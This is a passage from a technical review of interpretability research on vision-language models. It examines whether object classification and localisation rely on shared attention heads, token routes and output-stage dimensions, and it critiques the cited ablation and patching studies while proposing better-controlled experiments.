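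A swap test could settle whether the two sets of components do similar work for the matched prompts with answers of "dog" or "cat" and "left" or "right". The researcher would run the localisation prompt with the classification circuit's components at the question. If the model still answered "left" correctly, their functions would be similar even though the two sets share few components. If it failed, and the original circuit and random replacements behaved as expected, that would be much better evidence of a functional difference than any count. Swapping the components at the last token would be a harder test, because the classification components there have to produce the name of an animal and the localisation components a direction.

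### Neurons that several visual tasks share

Some evidence on shared neurons comes from VLMs themselves, but it doesn't cover bounding boxes. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared four tasks in LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B: answering questions about a picture, reading text in it, writing a caption, and judging which captions match it. They used the same 12,000 COCO pictures for all four tasks and changed only the instruction, except in the reading task, where they also drew a blue box around the text to be read. The models were therefore given a location in that task, but no task required them to produce one.

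They first found the attention heads that mattered most for each task. They then scored each neuron by how strongly it pushes the model towards the words of the correct answer:

contribution = (*z* **w**) · **u**

Here *z* is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, **w** is the vector that the neuron adds, scaled by *z*, and **u** is the direction that represents the answer's words. A neuron ranks highly if disrupting the important heads reduces its contribution. Masking the top 1% of neurons lowered performance by an average of 18.4% in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen, compared with 1.2% and 2.0% for random neurons.

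Two random sets that each contain 1% of the neurons would share only 1% of their members. Wang and colleagues report that many of the important neurons served more than one task, and that masking groups of shared neurons generally did more damage than masking neurons specific to the task. The most important groups usually included neurons for answering questions. Captioning was an exception, as masking a group tied to reading text did the most damage. When the researchers removed the text from the pictures, the neurons shared between captioning and question answering became the most important group.

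Some of this overlap may arise because the answers to the two tasks share words. For a picture of a cat on a shoe, the correct answer to the question is "cat", and the caption begins "A cat standing on top of a shoe". Since the method selects neurons that promote the words of the answer, it will tend to select the same neurons for both tasks, whether or not the model processed the picture in the same way.

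The same method could have the opposite effect on classification and localisation. For the dog, it would select neurons that promote "dog" in one task and neurons that promote digits in the other. The two sets could differ almost completely even if every earlier step was the same. The question-answering task does not compare classification with localisation either, because it mixes questions about kinds of object with questions about counting and position. Separating "What animal is this?" from "Which side is it on?", and giving both the same answer words, would test whether classification and localisation share neurons.

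## Testing whether one ability can be damaged without the other

To test whether the model has to identify a dog before it can locate it, researchers have to remove a head that helps identify the dog while the dog is in the picture. A count of shared heads cannot reveal such a dependence, and the mediation analysis could easily miss it because it patches one head at a time into a run on a picture without the dog. If a head's output indicates that a dog is present, patching it in could make the answer "yes" more likely but may do little for the box, because any heads that find the dog's edges would still be processing image tokens with no dog in them. The patched head would then have a high mediation fraction (MF) for classification and a low one for localisation, even if the model could not locate a dog without it.

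### Removing the highest-ranked heads

Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested this by disabling groups of heads. They ranked all heads by mean MF for each task, set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero, and measured localisation accuracy as they removed a growing share of heads. They ran the experiment separately on the localisation-critical heads, the classification-critical heads, and a control group of low-importance heads, whose MF is close to zero.

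Removing localisation-critical heads lowered localisation accuracy much more than removing the same number of low-importance heads. Removing even a large fraction of the low-importance heads made only a slight difference. The ranking therefore identifies heads that localisation needs. Removing classification-critical heads also sharply lowered localisation accuracy, although the two sets of critical heads overlap only partly.

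From this result and the attention knockout, Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model first identifies the object and then uses a smaller set of specialised heads to determine its extent. They call the findings "causal evidence" for this sequence in one place and evidence "consistent with" it in another. The second description is more accurate, because the ablation shows that localisation needs at least some of the classification-critical heads, but not what those heads contribute or whether they act first. The evidence about order comes mainly from the knockout, where localisation seemed to depend on additional layers after those that both tasks need.

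### Other explanations for the damage

The simplest alternative explanation is that removing the shared heads caused the damage. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the top 50 classification heads include 20 of the top 50 localisation heads, so removing the first group also removes 40% of the second. The overlap probably grows as more heads are removed. Removing 10% of the model's heads means removing 102 for each task. If both sets came from layers 11 to 16, which contain 192 heads, about 54 heads would be in both by chance (102 × 102 ÷ 192). The limited overlap that Schaumlöffel and colleagues report applies only to the top 50 heads for each task, or about 5% of the model's heads.

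Li and Subramani found that shared components can matter a great deal in text-only models. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components found in both circuits from those found in only one, and removed each group in turn. Removing the shared components did the most damage on five of the six tasks. Removing the components exclusive to one task mostly harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. These circuits include many feed-forward blocks, so the result may not carry over to a comparison of attention heads alone.

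Removing the components for one task can also harm another when there is no reason to think the model must do one before the other. In Li and Subramani's study, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating a different task's circuit (for whole components found with EAP-IG). The tasks included addition and working out which of two people a sentence refers to, and a model presumably does not need to identify a person before it can add.

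Attention heads can show the same pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, trained BERT, an early language model, on five text tasks at once and removed the 30% of heads that mattered most for each task. Removing the heads that mattered most for judging sentiment lowered accuracy on a question-answering task from 90.3% to 74.0%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 85.1%. Answering those questions hardly requires judging sentiment, so the two tasks probably both use some general-purpose heads. Classification and localisation may also share heads that the model needs for almost any question about a picture.

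Another explanation is possible. The yes/no prompt that Schaumlöffel and colleagues used to rank the classification heads names the dog, as the localisation prompt does, so both tasks require the model to match the word to something in the picture. Removing the heads that do this matching would harm both tasks, even if the model doesn't classify the animal before locating it.

Whether this conflicts with the proposed sequence depends on what "identifies" means. If it means finding the image tokens that match a given name, the two explanations are nearly the same. If it means recognising that the animal is a dog and not a cat, the experiment has not tested it. Researchers could test it by ranking the heads with the question "What is the animal in the image?", which gives the model no class name to match. If removing the top-ranked heads left localisation intact, localisation would depend on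 matching a name to the picture but not on coming up with the name.

Setting many heads to zero may also disrupt the model generally. A head's output is rarely zero in ordinary use, so later layers receive vectors unlike those in training. Removing low-importance heads only partly controls for this. In LLaVA, nearly all heads outside layers 11 to 16 have an MF close to zero, so most of the control heads are probably outside those layers. Removing a head near the end of the model might do less harm because few layers come after it. Random heads from the same layers as the critical ones would be a fairer comparison.

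Replacing each head's output with its average would be gentler than zeroing it, but may not change the result much. When Li and Subramani tried both methods on their component-level circuits, the accuracy losses from the two had a correlation of 0.97. Checking what the damaged model writes would probably be more useful, because a reply with only three numbers, or with a sentence instead of a box, scores zero for localisation even if the model still represents the dog's position.

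### What a double dissociation would add

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they use brain injuries to study language. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes two types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases but understand others relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with little content, and understand others poorly. Researchers who knew only about Broca's aphasia might conclude that speaking is harder than understanding and so suffers first from any injury, but Wernicke's aphasia makes that explanation much less likely.

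A double dissociation is a pair of results in which one kind of damage harms task A more than task B and another harms B more than A. In a VLM, damaging one set of attention heads would have to harm localisation more than classification, and damaging another set would have to do the reverse. One of these results alone would not be enough to show that the mechanisms differ, because any damage may affect the model's predicted boxes more than its object names.

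Schaumlöffel and colleagues report no classification accuracy after removing either set of heads, so their experiment does not show a double dissociation. It fills two of the four cells in the comparison:

| Heads removed | Localisation accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation-critical | Large fall | Not reported |
| Classification-critical | Large fall | Not reported |

The first missing cell is especially important for testing whether the model identifies the dog before locating it. If it does, removing heads that only help to locate the dog should leave the model able to name it. If naming fails too, either both tasks depend on some of the same processing or naming depends on locating.

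### A complete experiment

To fill in the table, a researcher could rank the heads in LLaVA-1.5 7B with matched prompts, such as those that call for "dog" or "cat" and "left" or "right". If the two top-50 lists again share 20 heads, there are 30 localisation-only heads, 30 classification-only heads and 20 shared heads. The researcher would remove each group and each complete list separately, testing both tasks after each removal on photographs not used in the ranking.

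The controls are random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer as the group they are compared with. If all 80 listed heads were in layers 11 to 16, those layers would still have 112 other heads to draw from. The researcher should draw perhaps 100 sets for each group, because Kadir and Sonntag found that random sets of heads can differ enormously in their effects. The test is whether disabling the group does more damage than disabling nearly all of the random sets.

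Because each prompt has two possible answers, a model that guesses will be right about half the time. The share of the original ability that remains is therefore

remaining share = (accuracy after removal − 50%) ÷ (original accuracy − 50%)

If accuracy falls from 98% to 62% and chance is 50%, the remaining share is (62 − 50) ÷ (98 − 50) = 25%. The table gives invented remaining shares, in per cent, for three ways the two tasks could be related.

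| Heads removed | Common stage: localisation | Common stage: classification | Independent: localisation | Independent: classification | One-way dependence: localisation | One-way dependence: classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation-only (30) | 65 | 94 | 35 | 95 | 30 | 95 |
| Classification-only (30) | 93 | 70 | 94 | 36 | 36 | 34 |
| Shared (20) | 25 | 28 | 84 | 85 | 72 | 75 |
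| All localisation heads (50) | 20 | 26 | 28 | 82 | 22 | 72 |
| All classification heads (50) | 24 | 18 | 80 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| Random, same layers (50) | 92 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 93 |

If the two tasks share a common stage, both need the shared heads and then use their own heads for the final steps. Removing the shared heads therefore ruins both tasks, while removing the classification-only heads barely affects localisation. If the mechanisms are independent, each task suffers mainly from the loss of its own heads. If the dependence is one-way, localisation needs the output of the classification-only heads, so removing those heads harms both tasks, but removing the localisation-only heads leaves classification almost intact.

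The published experiment corresponds to the localisation columns for the two complete lists. The values there are 20 and 24 with a common stage and 22 and 20 with a one-way dependence. These are nearly the same, so a large fall in localisation after removing all the classification-critical heads cannot distinguish between the two. Removing only the 30 classification-only heads would distinguish them, because localisation would keep 93% of its original ability with a common stage and 36% with a one-way dependence.

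Real results would be less clear-cut, because some classification-only heads would have narrowly missed the localisation list. The researcher could reduce this problem by excluding heads close to the cut-off, or by choosing classification-only heads whose MF for localisation is near zero. The groups also differ in size, so it would help to repeat the test with 20 heads from each.

A further experiment could test whether the classification-only heads matter because they affect the localisation heads. The researcher would remove the classification-only heads while the dog is in the picture, then restore the localisation heads' outputs from an undamaged run on the same picture. If the correct answer came back, the damage would have reached the answer mainly through the localisation heads, as the proposed sequence predicts. If it did not, the removal would also have disturbed something else that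 the answer needs. Even if the correct answer came back, the experiment would not show whether the classification-only heads had recognised a dog or only matched the word "dog" to the picture.

Even if no group of heads produced a double dissociation, the two tasks could have separate mechanisms at a finer level. In Li and Subramani's study, the average difference between the effects of ablating a task's own circuit and ablating another task's rose from 0.7 to 29.4 percentage points when the circuits consisted of individual neurons.

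### A score for dissociation

The 2023 study of BERT and similar models offers a way to summarise such results. For tasks A and B, Li and colleagues first calculate relative performance, which is the score after removing some heads divided by the original score. They write the relative performance on A after removing B's most important heads as RP*A*(*H*B). The dissociation scores are then

*D*A = RP*A*(*H*B) − RP*A*(*H*A)

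*D*B = RP*B*(*H*A) − RP*B*(*H*B)

*D* = (*D*A + *D*B) ÷ 2

*D*A is positive if performance on task A drops more when its own heads are removed than when task B's are. Li and colleagues call the result a double dissociation if *D*A and *D*B are both positive, and a distinct one if the average *D* is at least 10%. They call it a single dissociation if one score is above 10% and the other is negative.

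Using the complete lists from the invented table, and the remaining shares as relative performance, the scores are:

| Pattern | Localisation score | Classification score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common stage | 24 − 20 = 4 | 26 − 18 = 8 | 6 |
| Independent | 80 − 28 = 52 | 82 − 27 = 55 | 53.5 |
| One-way dependence | 20 − 22 = −2 | 72 − 18 = 54 | 26 |

The one-way dependence is a single dissociation, but its average of 26% is well above the 10% threshold, so someone who saw only the average might mistake it for a double dissociation. Researchers should therefore report both scores. The published VLM experiment provides the measurements for the localisation score, but two measurements needed for the classification score are missing.

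Li and colleagues applied the method to seven text-only models and ten pairs of tasks. Both scores were positive for every pair after the models trained on the two tasks together. In the base version of BERT, the average reached 10% for four pairs. When they froze BERT's internal layers and trained only the output layers, most scores were small, which suggests that much of the specialisation developed during training on the tasks. Scores tended to be lower for more similar tasks.

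However, both scores can be positive without a double dissociation in the stricter sense neuropsychologists usually require. One of the pairs consisted of sorting news articles by topic and QNLI, which involves judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Heads removed | News topics, accuracy | QNLI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 91.1% |
| Most important for news topics | 85.9% | 65.0% |
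| Most important for QNLI | 92.4% | 53.0% |

The dissociation scores are 6.9% for news topics and 13.3% for QNLI, so the average of 10.1% just passes the threshold. But when the heads for news topics were removed, QNLI lost 29% of its accuracy and the news task lost only 9%. QNLI lost more accuracy whichever task's heads were removed, perhaps because, as Li and colleagues suggest, tasks that compare two texts depend more on attention. The same could happen in a VLM if predicting boxes were easier to disrupt than naming objects. Both removals would then reduce localisation more than classification, even though both dissociation scores were positive.

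The scores also aren't corrected for guessing. QNLI has two possible answers, so an accuracy of 53.0% is barely better than chance, yet the formula counts it as 58% of the original performance. Measuring performance above chance, as in the invented experiment, avoids this problem.

### Lesions that share heads in language models

Removing the shared heads alone, as in the complete experiment, may not reveal what they contribute. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* gives a reason for this caution. The researchers asked 11 language models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal made the answers resemble the speech of people with aphasia. They judged the resemblance with a classifier trained mostly on transcripts of real speakers.

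For each target type, such as Broca's aphasia, they removed heads until the classifier gave that type a probability above 0.5, then put heads back as long as the probability stayed above 0.5. The lesion is the set of heads that remained removed. Across 13 pairs of Broca and Wernicke lesions, each pair from the same model and prompt, the two lesions shared a total of 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance. Two recognisably different kinds of damage can therefore involve many of the same heads.

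The researchers also removed only the heads shared by two lesions for the same type of aphasia, one found with each prompt. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the Broca lesion had 101 heads for the Cinderella story and 87 for the sandwich, with 28 in common. Removing the complete lesions gave Broca probabilities of 0.89 and 0.64, while removing only the 28 shared heads gave 0.001 and 0.09. In all seven pairs of lesions with heads in common, removing only the shared heads did not produce the intended type of aphasia with either prompt, and neither did removing only the heads exclusive to one lesion.

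Removing only a third of a lesion's heads failed to produce the effect partly because of how the researchers built the lesions. They had already put back every head they could without losing the effect, so nearly all the remaining heads had to stay removed. When they tested 4,600 of these heads by putting back one at a time, the effect disappeared in 4,484 cases. The result therefore does not show that shared heads are generally unimportant.

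A VLM experiment should remove the complete lists of critical heads as well as their parts. Suppose localisation keeps 85% of its original ability without the 20 shared heads, 85% without the 30 classification-only heads, and 20% without all 50. Each group may be able to compensate for the loss of the other. A researcher who only removed the groups separately would wrongly conclude that localisation hardly needs the classification-critical heads.

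The lesions also usually caused broad damage, even when a single answer looked like a particular language disorder. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. Yet across all the successful lesions, the damaged models got a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. A VLM that gives bad bounding boxes after losing some heads may have a similarly broad problem. Researchers could check by asking it for the dog's position in words, the dog's colour, and the answer to a question that needs no picture.

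## Tracing the path from image tokens to a written answer

Removing an attention head can show that an answer depends on that head, but not which tokens carry information to the answer. Classification and localisation could use different heads along the same path, or different paths that share some heads. Salazar and colleagues traced these paths by changing whole groups of tokens instead of single heads.

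### Two routes to the last token

A VLM predicts the first word of its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about the dog has to reach that token. It can come straight from the image tokens (the direct route) or pass through query tokens such as "dog" first (the text route).

The researchers divide the prompt into image tokens, query tokens and the last token. The other tokens are special tokens, which mark things like the end of the picture or the start of the model's turn. None of the interventions changes the special tokens, which leaves a gap in some of the results.

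### Swapping the query tokens between two pictures

The main method, paired patching, uses two pictures that have different correct answers to the same question, such as the photograph of the dog and its mirror image. The researchers run the model on both, then run it on the original again while replacing the query tokens' vectors in every layer with those from the mirrored run. The query tokens now carry information that the dog is on the right, while the image tokens still carry information that it is on the left. The model's answer shows which of these two sources the last token relies on.

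The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. Questions about spatial relations ask where one object is in relation to another.

| Pictures | Task | Pairs | Answer follows image tokens (%) | Answer follows query tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Recognition | 200 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Coloured shapes | Localisation | 200 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Coloured shapes | Spatial relations | 200 | 2.0 | 98.0 |
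| Photographs | Recognition | 61 | 96.7 | 3.3 |
| Photographs | Localisation | 1,770 | 10.1 | 89.9 |
| Photographs | Spatial relations | 959 | 8.6 | 91.4 |

The model seems to name objects in photographs by the direct route and locate them by the text route. For single coloured shapes, it uses the direct route for both tasks.

Salazar and colleagues also patched one group of tokens in one layer at a time to find out when the information moves. They measured the effect with the restoration score, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the other picture's answer becomes as probable as it is in an ordinary run on that picture).

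For spatial relations, patching the image tokens changes the answer in early layers, patching the query tokens changes it in middle layers, and patching the last token changes it in late layers. Once the query tokens have the information, patching the image tokens no longer has any effect. For localisation in photographs, the patching score for the query tokens also gets close to 1 in the middle layers. For recognition, by contrast, patching the image tokens changes the answer throughout the network, while patching the query tokens has no effect in any layer.

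Query tokens can score near 0 and still contribute to the answer in ordinary use. Suppose the image tokens contribute 6 units of log odds for "dog" over "cat" and the query tokens add another 3. If the researchers swap in the query tokens from a picture of a cat, the total falls from 9 to 6 − 3 = 3. The model still gives "dog" a probability of about 0.95, so the restoration score for the query tokens is only about 0.05, even though they normally supply a third of the evidence. Measuring the change in log odds would reveal contributions like this.

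Some special tokens come after the question, so they can collect information from the image tokens and pass it to the last token. The researchers don't patch the special tokens, so information that took this route would count as direct. It is therefore safest to read "direct" as meaning that the information did not go through the words of the question.

The recognition result for photographs comes from only 61 pairs, and the model followed the image tokens in 59 of them. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 89% to 99%, so sampling error is unlikely to change the conclusion. Two larger versions of the model, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, followed the image tokens in all 73 and all 56 of their pairs, respectively. The narrow range of questions is a bigger limitation, since most of them are "What is the person holding?"

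### Why the route changes between shapes and photographs

In Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, localisation takes different routes for shapes and photographs, so it has no single fixed route in these models. LLaVA-1.5 7B uses the text route for localisation with both kinds of picture. The two tasks are best matched on the pictures of shapes, where both newer models use the direct route for both tasks. This makes it harder to argue that naming and locating need different routes.

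Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs contain distracting objects, so the model may have to find the named object before it can locate it. The results for spatial relations offer some support. Those pictures have the same layout as the localisation pictures plus a second shape in the centre, and the answers almost always followed the query tokens. But the question changed too, so a cleaner test would show the pictures with two shapes and ask only "Where is the circle in the image?"

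The prompts may also explain part of the difference. The localisation prompt names the object, so the model could easily collect information about the dog at the token "dog". The question "What is the person holding?" contains no word for the held object. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt for shapes names the circle and the model still uses the direct route. Naming the object may matter only when the picture contains several objects to choose from. The matched prompts that ask about "the animal" in both tasks would remove this difference in wording.

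The two tasks also use different kinds of photograph pairs. Each recognition pair consists of two unrelated photographs that suit the same question, while the localisation pairs are mirrored and so cover only left and right.

### Listing the possible answers

The prompt can change the route even when the images stay the same. When the recognition prompt lists the possible answers, patching the query tokens in the middle layers often changes the model's answer, for both shapes and photographs. Accuracy is almost the same with and without the list, so a change in difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. For localisation and spatial relations, listing the possible answers doesn't change which route dominates.

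Rewording the question makes little difference. Salazar and colleagues tried several versions of each prompt, such as "State the location of the dog in the image." When the task was to locate objects in photographs, the answers followed the query tokens in 84% to 94% of cases. When the task was to recognise shapes, every answer followed the image tokens, regardless of the wording.

One possible explanation is that the tokens of each listed word can attend to the picture and encode how well the word matches it, so the model only has to select the best match at the last token. Researchers could test this by patching only the listed words' tokens.

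The effect matters for the COCO study because both of its classification prompts contain the correct answer. If Schaumlöffel and colleagues had traced the routes, they might have found that classification went through the query tokens, as localisation in photographs does. Some of the heads that the tasks share could simply carry information to the word "dog" in the prompt.

### What happens when a route is unavailable

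In the second type of intervention, Salazar and colleagues use attention knockout to block one connection in all layers. The table gives the change in Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on photographs, in percentage points.

| Blocked connection | Recognition | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens to last token | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| Image tokens to query tokens | −2.7 | −18.3 |
| Query tokens to last token | +2.1 | −1.6 |

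Recognition normally uses the direct route, but blocking that route doesn't lower recognition accuracy, which rises by 1.4 points, or two pictures out of 146. Blocking the second step of the text route lowers localisation accuracy by only 1.6 points, although about 90% of the answers followed the query tokens in the patching experiment. The information may have gone through the special tokens instead, or the model may have switched to the direct route.

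The third intervention tests whether the query tokens alone are enough. The researchers give the model a picture of random noise and replace the query tokens' vectors in every layer with those from a run on the real picture. The image tokens now contain nothing useful. Qwen3-VL-4B still answers 95.8% of the localisation questions about photographs correctly, and 81.9% of the recognition questions. With a black picture in place of the noise, recognition rises to 91.7%. (The researchers include only questions that the model answers correctly in an ordinary run.)

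The query tokens contain enough information to name most of the objects, even though the last token normally relies on the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues call this route through the text a fallback. Earlier researchers found backup components in text-only language models, but they usually made up for only part of the loss.

For shape localisation, the noise experiment gave 100% accuracy but a restoration score of only 0.08. The model ranked "center" above the four allowed words for 399 of the 400 pictures, as it often did in ordinary runs.

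LLaVA-1.5 7B fits the flexible-fallback account less well. Salazar and colleagues report that patching gives a similar overall pattern for this model, with recognition taking the direct route. Yet blocking that route lowers its accuracy on shape recognition by only half a percentage point, while stopping the query tokens from attending to the image tokens lowers it from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without the image.

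The two results may be compatible, because paired patching can detect only information that differs between the two pictures. In a recognition pair, the shape changes while its colour and position stay the same. LLaVA's query tokens might carry information that both pictures share, such as the object's position, and the last token might use it to find the shape. Swapping the query tokens between the pictures would leave that information intact, while the knockout would remove it. The knockout may also just disrupt LLaVA more than it disrupts the newer models. A useful test would be to restore the blocked query tokens with vectors from a picture of another shape in the same place. If LLaVA then named the shape in the original picture, the query tokens would be supplying information other than the shape that is necessary for recognition.

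### Explaining an earlier disagreement

Two earlier studies of LLaVA models reached opposite conclusions about how information gets from the image tokens to the answer. Neo and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a set of 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started each answer with "It is a". They stopped the last token from attending to the object tokens and the tokens next to them. The model kept 67% of its original performance when they blocked this connection in all layers, and 82% when they blocked it only in layers 15 to 24. They concluded that the model takes information about the object directly from the image tokens in its middle to late layers.

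Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, concluded that the information goes through the question. They used six types of question about photographs and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer:

change = (*p*after − *p*before) ÷ *p*before

For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a change of −25%. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, stopping the last token from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30% for one type of question. Stopping it from attending to the picture had little effect on most types. The exception was a type that includes "In which part of the image is the dog?", where it had a small direct effect.

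The results of Salazar and colleagues suggest that both earlier studies may be right about their own tasks. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used offer two possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and listing answers shifts recognition towards the text route. Others ask about position, which in photographs goes mostly through the query tokens anyway. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name objects without giving it options, and the direct route dominates in that case.

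The two earlier studies also relied on knockouts, which understate the importance of the direct route if another route can take over. Neo and colleagues completely blocked the object's direct connection, and two thirds of the performance remained. Zhang and colleagues blocked only nine layers at a time, so information from the picture could still have reached the last token directly in other layers. The small effects in both studies are therefore weak evidence against a direct route.

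When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the question tokens to the picture around the first five layers, the probability of the answer fell by about 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 caused a second, smaller drop of about 21% for four of the six question types. They also blocked attention to the patches inside and outside the relevant objects' bounding boxes separately, and found that the first drop came mostly from the patches outside and the second from the patches inside. They infer that general information about the picture reaches the question tokens first, followed by information about the relevant objects.

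Blocking LLaVA-1.5 7B's query tokens from attending to a picture of a single shape could be disrupting the early stage. The later stage is close to layers 11 to 16, where Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the influential heads in LLaVA, because a nine-layer window around layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. The timing is similar for all six question types, so it may reflect how the model handles pictures in general more than how it classifies or locates objects.

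A longer answer gives the model more opportunities to read the image, because each word it has written can also attend to the image tokens. *What's in the Image?* (2024) reports that image descriptions failed completely when the query tokens could not attend to the image, even though the generated tokens still could. When only the generated tokens lost access, the descriptions still had an F1 score of 0.4, where 1 is perfect. The information in the query tokens was therefore essential for a description, but probably not enough for a good one. The same may be true of a bounding box, because the model writes it over many tokens and needs more detail than the word "left" contains.

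### Heads that researchers find after removing the object

The noise experiment raises the question of whether the mediation analysis overstates how much the model uses some attention heads. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take a head's output from a run on a picture with a dog and patch it into a run on a copy without the dog. If the head belongs to the text route, its output may restore the answer easily because the image tokens contain no competing object. In an ordinary run, the last token might depend mostly on the image tokens and very little on that head. The head would then have a high mediation fraction (MF) for classification even though the model normally made little use of it.

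The problem is probably less severe than in the noise experiment. Filling in the background leaves a realistic picture whose image tokens may provide evidence for the answer "no". Schaumlöffel and colleagues also patch one head at a time, while Salazar and colleagues replace the query tokens' complete vectors in every layer. The patched prompt tokens presumably include the last one, so the analysis should also detect heads on the direct route, but the ranking does not show which route a head belongs to.

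Ablating the localisation-critical heads lowered accuracy on pictures that contained the object, so the model cannot use these heads only as a backup. There is no corresponding result for classification, so the classification-critical heads could include some that matter mainly when the object is gone.

Using a pair of pictures with competing answers, such as the dog and cat versions of one photograph, would avoid the problem. A head would then score highly only if its output could override the information from the second picture in the rest of the model. If the same heads scored highest as in the original analysis, the lack of a competing answer there would not have mattered much.

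This objection applies less to the attention knockout in the COCO study, which covers all the tokens after the image and so closes both routes in the blocked layers. But because it closes both routes together, it cannot show whether the two tasks use different ones.

### The last layers and the writing of coordinates

Zhang and colleagues found signs that, after information reaches the last token, putting the answer into words can be a separate stage even for a single word. The model first produces a lower-case answer, such as "left", and later the capitalised "Left". They converted the last token's vector in each layer into probabilities for the next word. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 13B, the probability of the correct answer in lower case reached roughly 20% to 70%, depending on the type of question. It then fell almost to zero, while the probability of the capitalised version rose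 after about layer 20 of 40.

A bounding box takes more of this work, since the model has to turn a region into digits in the right order. Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, studied this stage in Qwen3-VL-4B, using single objects in COCO photographs. The model answers with short structured text containing the four coordinates. Each token's vector has 2,560 numbers, or dimensions, and the model scores every possible next token by taking a weighted sum of them. Juanico used these weights to rank the dimensions by how strongly each could affect the score of the coordinate token the model wrote, relative to the scores of alternatives.

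To test the top half of the ranking, Juanico raised every value below −0.5 in those 1,280 dimensions to −0.5, one layer at a time and only while the model was writing its answer. Juanico measured recall at an IoU of 0.5, the share of objects for which the model wrote a good enough box. The change did not lower recall in the tested layers up to 24, but it lowered recall by 3.4 percentage points in layer 32, 6.9 in layer 33, 17.2 in layer 34 and 0.5 in layer 35. Changing a random half of the dimensions in layer 34 had almost no effect.

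These layers are at the end of the 36-layer network. The localisation-critical heads in InternVL-3.5 8B, whose language model should also have 36 layers, are in layers 16 to 22. The two results fit a sequence in which a model finds the object in its middle layers and writes the digits in its last few. But the results come from different models and methods, and Juanico tested no layers between 24 and 32. The ranking also favours late layers by design, because it uses the weights that the model applies after its last layer. A dimension that pushes towards the digit 7 at the end may have a different role in layer 16, since many later layers will still change its value.

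Some of the damage was to the format of the answer. In layer 34, the share of replies with a readable box fell from 97.9% to 89.5%. Among the readable replies, recall fell from 58.0% to 45.6%, so the boxes also became less accurate. Juanico repeated the test with Kimi-VL-A3B, which writes plain coordinates in brackets, and found a similar effect in its last layers, but almost all the damage was to the format. Changing the top half just before the output left 29.4% of replies readable, compared with 35.6% for random halves. Recall among readable replies was similar, at 61.0% for the top half and 62.7% for random halves. Kimi-VL is a poor model for this test because it wrote a readable box only about a third of the time even without interference.

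### Restoring boxes after masking the object

Dimensions that affect the written digits may not contain the information needed to place the box. To test this, Juanico covered the object with a patch of the picture's average colour, which lowered recall to 7.4%. Juanico then replaced some dimensions of the final vector with their values from a run on the intact picture while the model wrote its answer. The recall recovered by replacing all 2,560 dimensions is the upper limit for this method.

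| Dimensions replaced | Recovery with top coordinate dimensions (%) | Recovery with random dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| 1,280 | 76.7 | 74.4 |

The number of dimensions replaced affects recall far more than which ones they are. When a patch covered only 40% of the object's box, replacing the top 1,000 coordinate dimensions gave a recall of 50.3%, slightly worse than the 52.1% for 1,000 random ones. The coordinate dimensions are therefore not a reliable set for restoring boxes. The model may also have trouble using a vector that mixes values from two pictures, whichever dimensions are replaced.

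This is a single-author preprint, and some of its details are reasons for caution. Two tables give different recall values, 13% and 54%, for what appears to be the same test with 500 coordinate dimensions. The ranking of dimensions also depends on which tokens each coordinate token is compared with. When Juanico compared each coordinate token only with other digits, the new top 500 had a Jaccard overlap of 0.24 with the original top 500. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.11, so the rankings agree more than expected by chance but do not identify a well-defined set of coordinate dimensions.

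The study also makes all its changes at the writing stage, after the model has processed the picture and the question, so the results provide little evidence about how the model finds the object. It has no classification task for comparison, so these dimensions may be for writing digits in general rather than for localisation in particular.

### How the output format can separate the tasks

The way a model writes coordinates can greatly affect how well it appears to locate objects. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write boxes in two formats, using the same 80,000 examples. Both formats express each coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 999. The dog's left edge is a quarter of the way across the picture, so its coordinate is 249.

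In the first format, each number is a single token, so the tokens for 249 and 250 have nothing in common. The second format uses three tokens per number, for the hundreds, tens and ones, with separate tokens for horizontal and vertical coordinates. A box takes 12 tokens, drawn from a set of 60 (2 directions × 3 places × 10 digits). The table gives the results on RefCOCO.

| Format | Correct at IoU 0.5 (%) | Correct at IoU 0.95 (%) |
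|---|---|---|
| One token per coordinate | 64.1 | 23.0 |
| One token per coordinate, with extra tuning | 74.0 | 26.3 |
| Three tokens per coordinate | 79.0 | 31.7 |

The second format does better even though Zhu and colleagues put extra effort into tuning the first. Training may have changed how each model finds objects as well as how it writes coordinates, so these figures don't isolate the writing stage. They do show that a low localisation score can partly reflect a format that is hard to learn.

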